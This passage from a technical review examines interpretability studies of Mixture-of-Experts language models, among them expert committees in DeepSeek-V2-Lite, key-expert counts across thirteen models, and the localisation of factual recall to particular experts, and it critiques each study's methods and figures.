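A second dataset partly addresses the problem of the shared ending. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 web texts in ten languages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and sorted them into four language groups. They cut texts off at 512 tokens, so the endings should vary more than those of exam questions, although many texts below that limit probably end with a full stop. In the 14 layers they report for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they again found committees of one to four experts, holding between 12 and 66 per cent of the weight.

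This shows that some experts rank high for several languages even without a shared exam format. The overlap could still be lower than on MMLU, because a committee requires only one expert in a layer to be in the top six for all four groups, and Wang and colleagues report no Jaccard similarity for C4.

The members also differ between C4 and MMLU. Only eight of the 28 committee places on C4 belong to experts that are on the MMLU committee of the same layer. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, so the committees do share a core, but most members change with the kind of text. Some of the other C4 members only narrowly missed selection on MMLU. For example, expert 16, the only C4 member in layer 11, was among the top experts for six of the nine MMLU groups.

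Experts could still specialize even if the same ones made up the top *k* for every subject, because an expert can rank high for all subjects and still contribute more to one of them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that in every layer examined, each domain had experts containing more than their expected share of the neurons selected only for that domain.

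### What happens when the committee is missing

Wang and colleagues tested whether committees matter by masking them in 11 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. They rescaled the remaining routing weights and had the model answer MMLU questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Layer | Experts masked | Their share of the routing weight | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
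| None | 0 | | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 52.0% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 0.03 | 0.38 |

These effects are large for so few experts, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare them with the effects of masking random experts, or other experts that run equally often. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* provides the random comparison for the same model. Removing two random experts from early layers left the MMLU score at 55 per cent, so removing experts is not harmful in itself. However, the random experts probably ran less often than committee members, and the comparison with experts that run equally often is still missing.

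The committees do not appear to contain super experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's super experts are expert 54 in layer 3 and expert 38 in layer 4, and neither is on its layer's committee. However, the only committee member in layer 5 is also numbered 38, so it could be the same expert if the two studies' layer numbers differ by one. Qwen3's three super experts are not on the committees under either numbering. The lack of overlap is unsurprising because Wang and colleagues looked at the last token, not the first.

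The committee results look implausibly large compared with those for the super experts. In the super-expert study, removing both super experts lowered the MMLU score from 55 to 42 per cent. Ali and colleagues repeated the removal with a different scoring method and found a loss of only 2.5 points. Yet masking one ordinary expert in layer 21 apparently caused a loss of 34 points.

The damage also bears little relation to how much Wang and colleagues removed. Masking four experts with 70.5 per cent of the weight in layer 19 left 7 per cent of the answers correct, while masking one expert with 22.1 per cent in layer 21 left 5 per cent correct. The share of missing answers is almost the same in every layer. If losing the committee caused the damage, masking a larger committee should usually cause more. This uniformity suggests a common cause, perhaps in how the mask works or how Wang and colleagues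 scored the answers.

The scores are also too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. With the committee of layer 26 masked, the model answered 62 per cent of the questions but got only about 5 per cent of those right. Many of the answers counted as wrong may therefore not have been valid choices. The intact model's score of 0.39 is also well below the 0.55 in the super-expert study, which suggests a demanding answer format or strict scoring.

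Rescaling may also have caused the collapse. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained with routing weights that sum to well below one, and Ali and colleagues found that increasing the remaining weights after removing experts harms this model. But when they removed a quarter of the experts from every expert layer and rescaled the scores over those that remained, average accuracy on nine tests fell only from 67.2 to 64.9 per cent. Their removals were milder because they chose the experts that seemed least useful, but this kind of rescaling still seems unable to cause a collapse when only one layer is changed. Wang and colleagues might instead have made the six active weights sum to one, which would amplify the routed experts far more, but they do not specify their method.

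In Wang and colleagues' committee test, masking experts does more damage in deeper layers. Sharma and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they masked 40 per cent of the experts in the last ten layers, 80 of 100 code translations stayed identical or similar to the intact model's, compared with 64 when they masked the same share in the first ten. Sharma and colleagues masked the experts with the smallest parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues masked those with the most routing weight. A late layer could depend on a few heavily used experts and still work well without many of the others.

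### Reconciling the test with the single-position audit

The audit by Engmann and colleagues found only small effects in the same model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but this contradicts the committee test less than it seems to. For that model, they published how much more damage it does to remove the highest-ranked active expert than the lowest-ranked one, not how much damage either removal does. OLMoE was the only model in which they removed up to seven experts.

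How often the router selects an expert is the closest of the tested statistics to committee membership. In the three deepest layers tested, removing the more frequently selected expert tended to do more damage, with effect sizes of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.14. The direction agrees with the committee test, but none of these effects passed the corrected threshold, and all are far too small to suggest a collapse.

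Both experiments left DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two shared experts running, so shared experts do not explain the difference. The number of affected tokens might explain it. Engmann and colleagues removed an expert at one token, while Wang and colleagues apparently masked the committee at every token. If so, later attention layers would collect information from many slightly damaged vectors, and the damage could add up.

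That explanation doesn't account for the worst result, the fall to 0.03 in layer 26. This is the last layer, so no attention follows it, and masking at earlier tokens cannot affect the token where the model chooses its answer. If the answer is a single letter, masking the committee throughout the question has the same effect as masking it only at the last token. The worst result may therefore come from a removal at a single position, much like those in the audit.

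Apart from rescaling and scoring, the most likely reason the results differ is the kind of position each study measured. Engmann and colleagues averaged over positions in Wikipedia text, and in OLMoE's last layer the damage was concentrated at a minority of them. An exam score depends on the same kind of position in every question, and Wang and colleagues masked the experts that the router favors there. If removing experts does a lot of damage at that kind of position, the score can collapse even though the same removal would hardly change the average loss on ordinary text. The masked experts would then be necessary for giving an answer in the expected form, a much narrower role than supporting reasoning in all 57 subjects.

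Masking the committee only at the answer token, and then only at the other tokens, would test this explanation. Rescaling the weights without masking any expert would show how much of the damage comes from the rescaling.

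## Counting the experts that contribute to a task

The committee study ranked experts by routing weight, which does not show whether an expert's output helps produce the answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin et al., 2025) instead scored how much each expert's output adds to the prediction. It concludes that a task usually relies on many experts together, and that the experts are hard to interpret as independent, task-specific units. A third-party listing marks the paper's ICLR 2026 submission as withdrawn, and no later version seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

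### From neurons to key experts

Ying and colleagues start from an expert's internal channels, which they call neurons. When neuron *j* of expert *i* is active, it adds a fixed vector *d* to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation *a* and the expert's routing weight *g*. If *W*<sub>y</sub> is the column for token *y* in the model's final matrix, and we ignore the final normalization, the neuron changes the logit of that token by

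$$c_{ij}(y) = g_i\,a_{ij}\,(d_{ij}\cdot W_y)$$

With a routing weight of 0.2, an activation of 3 and a product *d* · *W*<sub>y</sub> of 0.5, the neuron adds 0.3 to the logit. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. Unlike the cosines in *MoE Lens*, it leaves out the residual stream that entered the layer. But it covers only the direct path to the output, so it doesn't count what an early expert contributes by preparing information for a later layer.

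At each token of the model's answer, Ying and colleagues score the neurons for the token that the model produced, and select the top 0.1 per cent in each layer. They mark an expert for that sample if it contains a selected neuron at any token of the answer. An expert is "key" to a task *T* if they mark it in at least 60 per cent of the samples:

$$\text{key}(T) = \left\{\,e : \frac{\text{samples that mark } e}{\text{all samples in } T} \ge 0.6\right\} \qquad \text{share of key experts} = \frac{|\text{key}(T)|}{\text{all experts in the model}}$$

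The ARC test, for example, has 1,172 science questions, so a key expert must be marked in at least 704 of them.

A task's key experts can contribute at different tokens, for example one to the digits in a solution and another to the words between them. Fully trained OLMoE has about 166 key experts on ARC, or ten per layer, although only eight per layer can run on any one token. Even a model that ran one expert per layer for each token could have many key experts, so a high count is compatible with the claim that one expert dominates at each token.

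The main text sets the neuron threshold at one per thousand, but the appendix gives 1 per cent. In an OLMoE layer of 65,536 neurons, these come to 66 and 655 neurons respectively. The lower figure is probably right, since the captions of the results repeat it. The appendix may have a per cent sign where a per mille sign belongs. Ying and colleagues also tried 0.08 and 0.2 per cent when counting the neurons a task uses, but not when calculating the share of key experts.

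The other problem is in the scoring formula. In most of these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input, but the formula as printed uses only one. The missing number can be negative, and then a neuron that lowers the logit would appear to raise it. Ying and colleagues report a variant that includes both numbers, which raises the share of key experts on GSM8K from 11.9 to 16.8 per cent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only from 31.4 to 33.1 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The ranking of models changes little, but the share for a particular model may be far off.

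### Thirteen models

Ying and colleagues tested 13 finished models on seven sets of problems in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The table shows some of their results for GSM8K. The last column gives the percentage of neurons in the key experts that they selected at least once during the test.

| Model | Active routed experts | Accuracy | Key experts | Neurons used in key experts |
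|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 70.4% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 90.0% | 11.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 91.4% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 10 of 512 | 93.6% | 2.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 87.9% | 31.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 85.7% | 24.2% | 10.5% |

The two GPT-OSS models have the highest share of key experts on all seven tests. Ying and colleagues infer that stronger models tend to involve more experts while using fewer neurons in each. But Qwen3-Next, which has the lowest share of key experts and uses a large part of each, scored higher than both GPT-OSS models on every test. From Qwen3-30B-A3B to its successor, Qwen3-Next, the share of key experts fell sharply as performance improved.

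Ying and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Next's low share to the model having only one shared expert among 513. A simpler explanation is that its router chooses among many more experts. If routing were even, each expert would run on about one token in 51, compared with one in 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it would have fewer chances to be marked. This does not explain the share in GPT-OSS-120B, where each expert would run on only one token in 32.

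The inverse relation between the last two columns is partly arithmetic. If the method selects a fixed fraction of neurons in each layer, spreading them over more experts leaves fewer selected neurons per expert.

### The model utilization index

The neuron selection also yields the model utilization index, or MUI, which is the fraction of all neurons that the method selects at least once over an entire test:

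$$\text{MUI}(T) = \frac{\text{distinct neurons selected in any sample of } T}{\text{all neurons in the experts}}$$

Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, introduced the index for ordinary models, as a measure of how much effort a model spends on a task. For models of about 7 billion parameters and six tests combined, they fitted the curve

$$\text{MUI} = 26.05 - 3.53\,\ln P$$

where *P* is accuracy and both quantities are percentages. A model with 50 per cent accuracy would use 12.2 per cent of its neurons and a perfect one 9.8 per cent. They interpret a low index combined with high accuracy as a sign of broader ability.

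Ying and colleagues see the same tendency in Mixture-of-Experts models and single out GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS-20B has an index of 1.6 per cent on GSM8K, against 7.2 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, that result depends on how neurons are scored. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, the index for GPT-OSS-20B rose to 4.7 per cent, above DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 3.4 per cent. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also had the lower index on the other three tests they repeated, although they state that GPT-OSS consistently has the lowest. The share of key experts depends less on the scoring, since GPT-OSS-20B had the highest share under all three methods.

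The index also grows with the number and variety of samples, because a neuron needs to be selected only once to count. This makes it hard to compare the index for HumanEval's 164 problems with the index for the 4,000 questions taken from MMLU. For MMLU and BBH, another broad test, Ying and colleagues followed the sampling method of *EffiEval* (2025), which chooses questions that together activate as many neurons as possible. This would tend to raise the index. It may also lower the share of key experts, since fewer experts will contribute to 60 per cent of a deliberately varied set.

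### Does collaboration grow during training?

Muennighoff and colleagues published OLMoE's weights at many points in its training, so Ying and colleagues could repeat the count at ten checkpoints, from 0.5 trillion to 5 trillion training tokens. They report that the share of key experts grows during training.

| Test | Accuracy at first and last checkpoint | Key experts at first and last checkpoint |
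|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.8% → 6.0% | 6.9% → 9.5% |
| MATH | 3.3% → 4.9% | 8.2% → 7.8% |
| ARC | 25.7% → 60.5% | 14.2% → 16.2% |
| HumanEval | 8.5% → 14.6% | 10.7% → 13.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 10.4% → 23.8% | 11.6% → 14.2% |
| BBH | 25.7% → 30.2% | 11.5% → 10.4% |
| MMLU | 27.2% → 50.1% | 11.2% → 13.4% |

Between the first and last checkpoints, the share rises on five tests and falls on two, but it changes unevenly. On ARC it was higher after 1 trillion tokens, at 16.9 per cent, than at the end. On MBPP it fell from 14.6 to 11.3 per cent between 3.5 and 4 trillion tokens, while accuracy rose from 16.0 to 20.8 per cent. These swings are as large as the overall growth, so the evidence for a steady trend is weak.

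By contrast, the share of neurons used within the key experts on ARC rose from 19.0 to 30.6 per cent by 1.5 trillion tokens and then fell to 24.3 per cent. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model first uses many neurons and later relies on fewer of them, while more experts contribute.

OLMoE fails 94 per cent of the GSM8K problems even at the last checkpoint. The method credits experts for raising the logit of whatever token the model produces, so the key experts on this test are mostly those that help to write wrong solutions. Cao and colleagues found that the index did not differ significantly between an ordinary Llama model's correct and incorrect answers, and took this as evidence that the index is reliable. If the same holds for key experts, the count describes how the model writes about arithmetic, whether or not it can solve the problems.

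Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, offer a partial check on the growth claim. (This is a different team from the one behind the standing committees.) They followed OLMoE and an ordinary model, OLMo-7B, through training on 906 short prompts about facts and word relations. They scored each neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct word *w* when its output joins the residual stream *x*:

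$$I = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

From one checkpoint to the next, about 1 per cent of OLMoE's expert neurons accounted for 49 per cent of all increases in importance, compared with 26 per cent in OLMo. The most important 1 per cent also became more stable. The overlap between successive checkpoints, measured as a Jaccard similarity, fell to 0.17 after 200,000 training steps and then rose to 0.44, so about 61 per cent of these neurons stayed the same. Learning therefore seems to build on a small core of neurons rather than spread more and more evenly. This is compatible with a growing number of key experts, because 1 per cent of OLMoE's neurons is about 10,500, enough for ten in every expert.

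When Wang and colleagues masked the most important 1 per cent of neurons, the correct word was among the model's top ten predictions 35 per cent less often in OLMoE and 96 per cent less often in OLMo. They conclude that OLMoE stores knowledge in a more distributed way. Another explanation is that different facts depend on different experts. A single list of top neurons for all 906 prompts would then miss many of the neurons that any one fact needs, even if each fact needed very few. They also don't report masking random neurons, and the two models differ in training data and in how many parameters they use per token.

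### Shared experts as hubs

For models with shared experts, Ying and colleagues looked for experts that are key to several tests. The table shows what percentage of these are shared experts. The numbers in brackets estimate how many of them are routed experts, assuming that every shared expert is key to every test. This assumption fits the published percentages closely.

| Model | Key to GSM8K | Key to GSM8K and MBPP | Key to GSM8K, MBPP and MMLU |
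|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35.6% (98) | 61.4% (34) | 84.4% (10) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.4% (153) | 51.5% (49) | 91.2% (5) |
| Qwen3-Next | 7.0% (640) | 31.3% (105) | 49.0% (50) |

Ying and colleagues conclude that training concentrates responsibility for different tasks in the shared experts, which act as common hubs. Statistical tests showed that shared experts were strongly over-represented, with odds ratios above 54. But the study's design gives shared experts advantages that the tests don't adjust for, which makes this kind of result almost inevitable. A shared expert can be marked at every token, whereas a routed expert can be marked only when the router selects it. In the DeepSeek models, a small routing weight also lowers the routed expert's score.

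Dai and colleagues' removal of the shared expert is better, though imperfect, evidence that such experts matter.

The routed experts in the table are more informative than the shared experts, whose number stays the same from left to right and whose percentage rises only because fewer routed experts qualify. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has about 153 routed experts that are key to GSM8K, of which about 49 are also key to MBPP. If the two sets were unrelated, the overlap would be about 17. The tests therefore have more routed experts in common than chance would produce, but most of those that contribute regularly to mathematics do not contribute as regularly to programming. Only about five are key to all three tests, fewer than one per layer. This number should be much higher if the standing committees found at the end of exam questions were equally important while the model writes solutions and programs.

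On their project page, Ying and colleagues contrast this concentration with "many-hands" collaboration in models that have only routed experts, and attribute the difference to load balancing. However, DeepSeek's designs also balance their routed experts, and the shares of key experts do not separate models with shared experts from those without. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, which have no shared experts, have shares of 11.3 and 9.5 per cent, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with two per layer, has 11.9. Only GPT-OSS has a clearly different share, and it differs from the others in much more than its lack of shared experts. Isolating the effect of shared experts would require training otherwise identical models with and without them.

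### Longer answers give experts more chances

Because one token is enough to mark an expert, a longer answer can turn an occasional contributor into a key expert. Suppose that an expert has a 0.5 per cent chance of being marked at each token, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens marks it is

$$1 - 0.995^{\,n}$$

which is 39 per cent for 100 tokens and 63 per cent for 200. Doubling the length would carry this expert past the 60 per cent threshold without any change in what it does.

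Ying and colleagues limited answers to 131,072 tokens for GPT-OSS, 16,384 for Qwen3-235B and 1,024 for models that do not write out long reasoning. On all seven tests, the two GPT-OSS models also had the highest shares of key experts, followed by Qwen3-235B and then all the others. Answer length is therefore a plausible explanation for the high share in GPT-OSS, although Ying and colleagues do not report how long the answers actually were.

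To check whether length affected their measures, Ying and colleagues split the samples in each of three domains into a longer and a shorter half. In both halves, more varied data activated more neurons and more experts, and they conclude that long reasoning does not inflate their measures. For experts, however, they dropped the 60 per cent requirement and counted every expert marked even once in the whole set. This typically included over 90 per cent of experts, so length could have little visible effect. Cao and colleagues found no significant difference in the index between long and short samples, but they tested an ordinary model, and their result concerns neurons, not experts that must reach a threshold. Neither comparison covers differences in length between models.

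### What the masking test supports

Ying and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons affect the answers by masking those selected on ARC or GSM8K and measuring accuracy on both tests. Accuracy fell much faster than when they masked the same number of random neurons, particularly when they masked between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of neurons. Masking the ARC neurons lowered accuracy on both tests, while masking the GSM8K neurons had little effect on ARC. They attribute this difference to the wider range of abilities that ARC requires.

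It is unclear which model the main figure shows, because the text attributes the result to GPT-OSS but the caption names Llama-3-8B, which has no experts. Cao and colleagues had published the same test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same two datasets and a similar description, so the caption may be left over from that paper. The appendix has more masking results, described as covering other models.

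The random neurons are also a weak control, because most of a Mixture-of-Experts model's neurons belong to experts that are inactive at any given token. Masking those neurons has no effect at that token.

Even with a better control, the test would measure the effect of masking neurons, not how many experts a task needs. Masking the top neurons in a hundred experts at once could ruin performance because all hundred matter or because only three do. Ying and colleagues did not remove key experts individually or as a group, so they cannot tell whether a task depends on one dominant expert, several experts that can substitute for each other, or several that are all needed together.

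The method also selects the top neurons separately in each layer, so every layer adds neurons to the count, however little it affects the prediction. In OLMoE, the first layer adds as many as the last, although Engmann and colleagues found that removing experts from the first layer affects the loss far less than removing them from the last.

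## Factual recall: blocking the experts that hold a fact

Solving a word problem takes many tokens, and each can use different experts. Recalling a fact may take only one token, such as "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is the city of". If any ability depends on a single expert or a handful of them, it is most likely factual recall.

### Shared experts for the basics, routed experts for the details

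Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral 8x7B in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, using prompts on 12 relations, such as a country and its capital or a fruit and the color of its flesh. They scored each neuron by how much its output, multiplied by its expert's routing weight, raises the log-probability of the correct word.

The paper computes similar scores for attention and compares the gains layer by layer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the first 13 of 24 layers account for 6 per cent of the experts' total gain, and the last five account for half. Like direct logit attribution, the score does not count what an early expert contributes by preparing information for a later layer.

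Li and colleagues derive a "basic-refinement" framework from these scores and a set of removals. In this framework, shared experts do the general steps, such as recognizing that "Canada" is a country and that the question is about a capital. Routed experts then refine the result by finding candidate cities and selecting Ottawa.

They measure the effect of removing experts by how often the correct answer is among the model's ten most probable tokens, and by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank. If the correct answers to three prompts rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. The table shows the results when only some of Qwen1.5-MoE's experts ran in each layer.

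| Experts running | Correct answer in top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Shared expert and four routed (normal) | 85% | 0.63 |
| Shared expert and top routed expert | 82% | 0.59 |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 4% | 0.01 |
| Shared expert only | 3% | 0.01 |
| Top routed expert only | 0% | 0 |

This experiment includes a control that *MoE Lens* lacked, a run with the shared expert and no routed ones. Recall nearly vanished without routed experts, and adding the top-ranked one in each layer restored almost all of it. For facts in this model, one routed expert per layer therefore supplies most of what four do. The second-ranked expert could not replace it, though its lower routing weight may partly explain why it did worse. Similarly, Mixtral had the correct answer in its top ten 86 per cent of the time with one active expert and 90 per cent with the usual two. OLMoE, which has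 no shared experts, needed more than one expert per layer, scoring between 15 and 19 per cent with one and 81 per cent with three.

The shared expert and the top routed expert clearly depend on each other, but this doesn't show that one handles basics and the other refinement. Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert has as many neurons as the four active routed experts combined, so removing it from every layer would probably ruin recall whatever its role. Another piece of evidence is that 75 per cent of the 100 highest-scoring neurons belong to shared experts, but their size alone would give them 50 per cent if high scores were spread evenly across active neurons. Low routing weights also reduce the scores of neurons in routed experts.

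Two of Li and colleagues' own observations fit the framework poorly. In their worked example, the expert that recognizes Canada as a country is routed expert 59 in layer 20. They also found that the important neurons in shared experts differ between relations (those for capitals and languages typically overlap by less than 5 per cent), and they describe the shared experts' role as task-specific.

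### Blocking the ten most used experts

For each relation, Li and colleagues ranked the routed experts across the whole model by how often the router selected them, then blocked the top one, five or ten. The table shows the MRR before and after they blocked ten. The last row is the average of their published figures for all 12 relations.

| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
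| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Person and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Fruit and inside color | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Object and category | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| Average of 12 relations | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.78 |

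The abstract reports a 43 per cent drop on geographic tasks in Qwen1.5-MoE and a 76 per cent drop in OLMoE. The first figure matches the result for capitals, but the second appears to be a mistake. OLMoE's MRR for capitals fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24 per cent, and its largest drop on any relation was 46 per cent. Qwen1.5-MoE therefore lost more on capitals, although OLMoE lost more on average, about 25 per cent compared with 7 per cent.

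Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's greater robustness to its depth and its shared experts. Mixtral is evidence against the shared-expert explanation, because it has no shared experts and lost the least. Depth fits the order of the averages, since Mixtral has 32 layers, Qwen1.5-MoE 24 and OLMoE 16. But the three models also differ in training data and expert size, so comparing them can't establish a cause. Li and colleagues offer another explanation for Mixtral, which is that its few large experts may have started as copies of the same network and remained similar.

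Blocking ten experts also disturbs the models unequally. For the five relations in the table, OLMoE's five most used experts are all in layers 12 to 15, while Qwen1.5-MoE's are spread over layers 16 to 23, so blocking is more likely to remove several active experts from the same layer in OLMoE.

The claimed difference between subjects has even less support. Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge of geography depends on a concentrated core of experts, while knowledge about objects is more distributed and so less affected by losing them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the result for capitals fits this claim, but blocking experts hardly changed recall of languages and birthplaces. In OLMoE, it reduced recall of fruit colors more than recall of any of the three geographic relations.

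Blocking a single expert never lowered the MRR by more than 21 per cent, so none of these relations has an expert whose loss makes recall fail. However, Li and colleagues blocked the experts most used for a whole relation, and the group needed for a single fact, such as one country's capital, could be smaller. They also did not block random experts for comparison.

They also did not test whether blocking the experts for one relation spares the others, but one comparison is possible. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the same five experts are the most used both for naming a word's first letter and for naming its last. Blocking them lowered the MRR from 0.96 to 0.93 on first letters and from 0.27 to 0.12 on last letters. Blocking the experts a task uses most can therefore have little effect on that task, and blocking the same experts can do far more harm to a task the model already does poorly.

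OLMoE is fragile, but less so than an ordinary model of similar size, according to *Deconstructing Pre-training* by Wang and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers. Removing the ten most important attention heads reduced the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten by less than 10 per cent in OLMoE and by about 50 per cent in the ordinary model.

### Finding experts by comparing languages

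Models often know a fact in one language but fail to recall it in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, use these failures to look for experts tied to a single fact. They studied GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B as follows:

1. They asked each factual question in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly in some languages only.
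2. For each language, they averaged every expert's routing weight over all tokens of the question and answer, then subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language.
3. They excluded the first and last five or six layers, which deal more with the language of the text. They also excluded experts that were among the top 1 per cent by weight for more than 5 per cent of a dataset's questions.
4. For each remaining expert, they used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, to check whether its weight was higher in the languages with correct answers (*p* ≤ 0.05).
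5. They kept experts whose median weight differed enough between the two groups of languages, up to 25 per question.
6. They deactivated all the selected experts together by lowering their router scores, let other experts run instead, and asked the question again in every language.

Step 4 alone would select, by chance, more than 200 of the roughly 4,500 experts searched, so the evidence for the selected experts depends on the last step.

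| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one selected expert | 381 of 482 | 325 of 419 |
| Average number of selected experts | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost without the selected experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost without the experts selected for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost without as many random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions no longer answered correctly in any language | 69 | 38 |

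Removing roughly 0.3 per cent of a model's experts also made some wrong answers correct. Bandarkar and colleagues subtract the rate of these corrections from the rate of lost answers, which leaves 44.1 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air and 32.0 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Random removals score just over 1 per cent on this measure.

Both controls are too weak, though, because the selected experts receive extra weight on the question by design and the control experts usually do not. A fairer control would remove experts that have equally high weights on the same question but whose weights do not differ between correct and incorrect answers.

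Another difficulty comes from averaging routing over the answer as well as the question. A correct answer contains different words from a wrong one, and these words affect routing. Some experts may therefore have been selected because they process the name "Homo habilis" once the model has started to write it, rather than because they helped recall it. Measuring routing only up to the first token of the answer would separate the two cases. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the experts they identified may support some step of retrieval rather than store the fact.

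### How many experts, and for which facts?

The average of about 20 experts per fact depends partly on the method's settings. On one of the three datasets, the method selected an average of 24.0 experts in GLM-4.5-Air, close to the limit of 25. When Bandarkar and colleagues tried other limits on another dataset, the damage leveled off beyond 25, so lower-ranked experts seem to add little. But they always removed the selected experts together, so two or three of them could account for most of the damage to a given fact.

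Recall also depends on more than a group of this size. More than half of the correct answers survived when the group was blocked, and GLM-4.5-Air could still answer 82 per cent of the questions correctly in at least one language. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model reaches the fact by another route, but failing to select the right experts would produce the same result. They also raised the selected experts' router scores in all languages and saw no benefit. The selected experts thus appear to be necessary for some answers but not sufficient.

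Removing experts was much less effective for questions that a model answered correctly in more than 80 per cent of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that such knowledge is more robust. A weaker statistical test could also contribute, because the model is wrong in few languages. With 11 correct languages and one wrong, even the most favorable ranking occurs by chance one time in 12 (8.3 per cent), so no expert can pass the 5 per cent threshold. However, the test is just as weak when the model is correct in few languages, and they found no clear loss of effectiveness there, which favors their explanation.

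The method cannot test facts that a model recalls in every language, because there are no failures to compare. The results therefore come from obscure facts that the model recalls unreliably, and a fact like the capital of France may be much harder to remove.

Recall of other facts mostly remains intact. Removing the experts selected for one question eliminated about 7 per cent of the correct answers to another, only two or three percentage points more than removing random experts. But Bandarkar and colleagues paired the questions at random, so most pairs probably had little in common. Researchers who edit facts in models usually run a stricter test. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026), for example, tests whether an edit leaves answers to neighboring prompts unchanged. The equivalent here would be to remove the experts for a question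 about *Homo habilis* and ask about other early humans.

### One expert that serves many facts

A third study, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026), restored experts instead of removing them. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the logit of "Virginia" exceeded that of a wrong answer, "Milan". They added noise to the tokens that name the road, which reduced this lead. They then restored part of the original computation at the last token and measured how much of the lead returned. They chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others.

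In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of all experts in layer 44 raised the lead by 0.90. Restoring only expert 69's output raised it by 0.46, about half as much, while the other active experts in the layer averaged about 0.06 each. This is strong evidence that one expert can contribute far more to recall than the others in its layer. However, expert 69 was the most effective active expert in only 53 of 115 cases, and restoring it never made the correct answer the model's first choice.

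Expert 69 was active for 116 of the 128 test facts, on subjects as different as countries, native languages and musical or literary genres. Its contribution still depends on the fact, because inserting the contribution from a different prompt had no benefit (−0.03). Removing the expert would probably affect many facts, although Lu and colleagues did not test this.

Lu and colleagues found no such expert in Mixtral. The expert they selected in layer 19 restored less than the other active expert, and only the two together reproduced the layer's effect. On average, this pair restored 0.30 more than other pairs of experts. Part of that margin is automatic, because an expert that ran neither with nor without the noise has nothing to restore. When they limited the comparison to experts that ran in at least one of the two cases, the margin was 0.18.

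Bandarkar and colleagues could not have selected an expert like Qwen's expert 69, because their search excluded the last six layers, which include layer 44, and experts with high weights on many questions. They report that most of the experts they selected were unique to one question, but their filters favor that result. A fact could depend both on a scattered group of such experts and on an expert in a late layer that helps produce the answers to many questions.

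## Keeping a group of experts and removing the rest

Blocking a small group of experts can stop a model from recalling an obscure fact, but this does not show whether those experts are sufficient on their own. Researchers test sufficiency by keeping a chosen set of experts in every layer and deleting the others. Attention and any shared experts usually stay in place, so a success shows only that the chosen set is sufficient in combination with them. It also gives only an upper limit on the number of experts needed, because a smaller, untested set might work as well.

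Most of these experiments come from engineers who want to save memory. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2022 in which researchers removed experts during fine-tuning until only one was left, and the model could still perform its one task well. But fine-tuning can train the last expert to do what the others did, so the result is weak evidence about the original model.

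### Mixtral with four or two experts per layer

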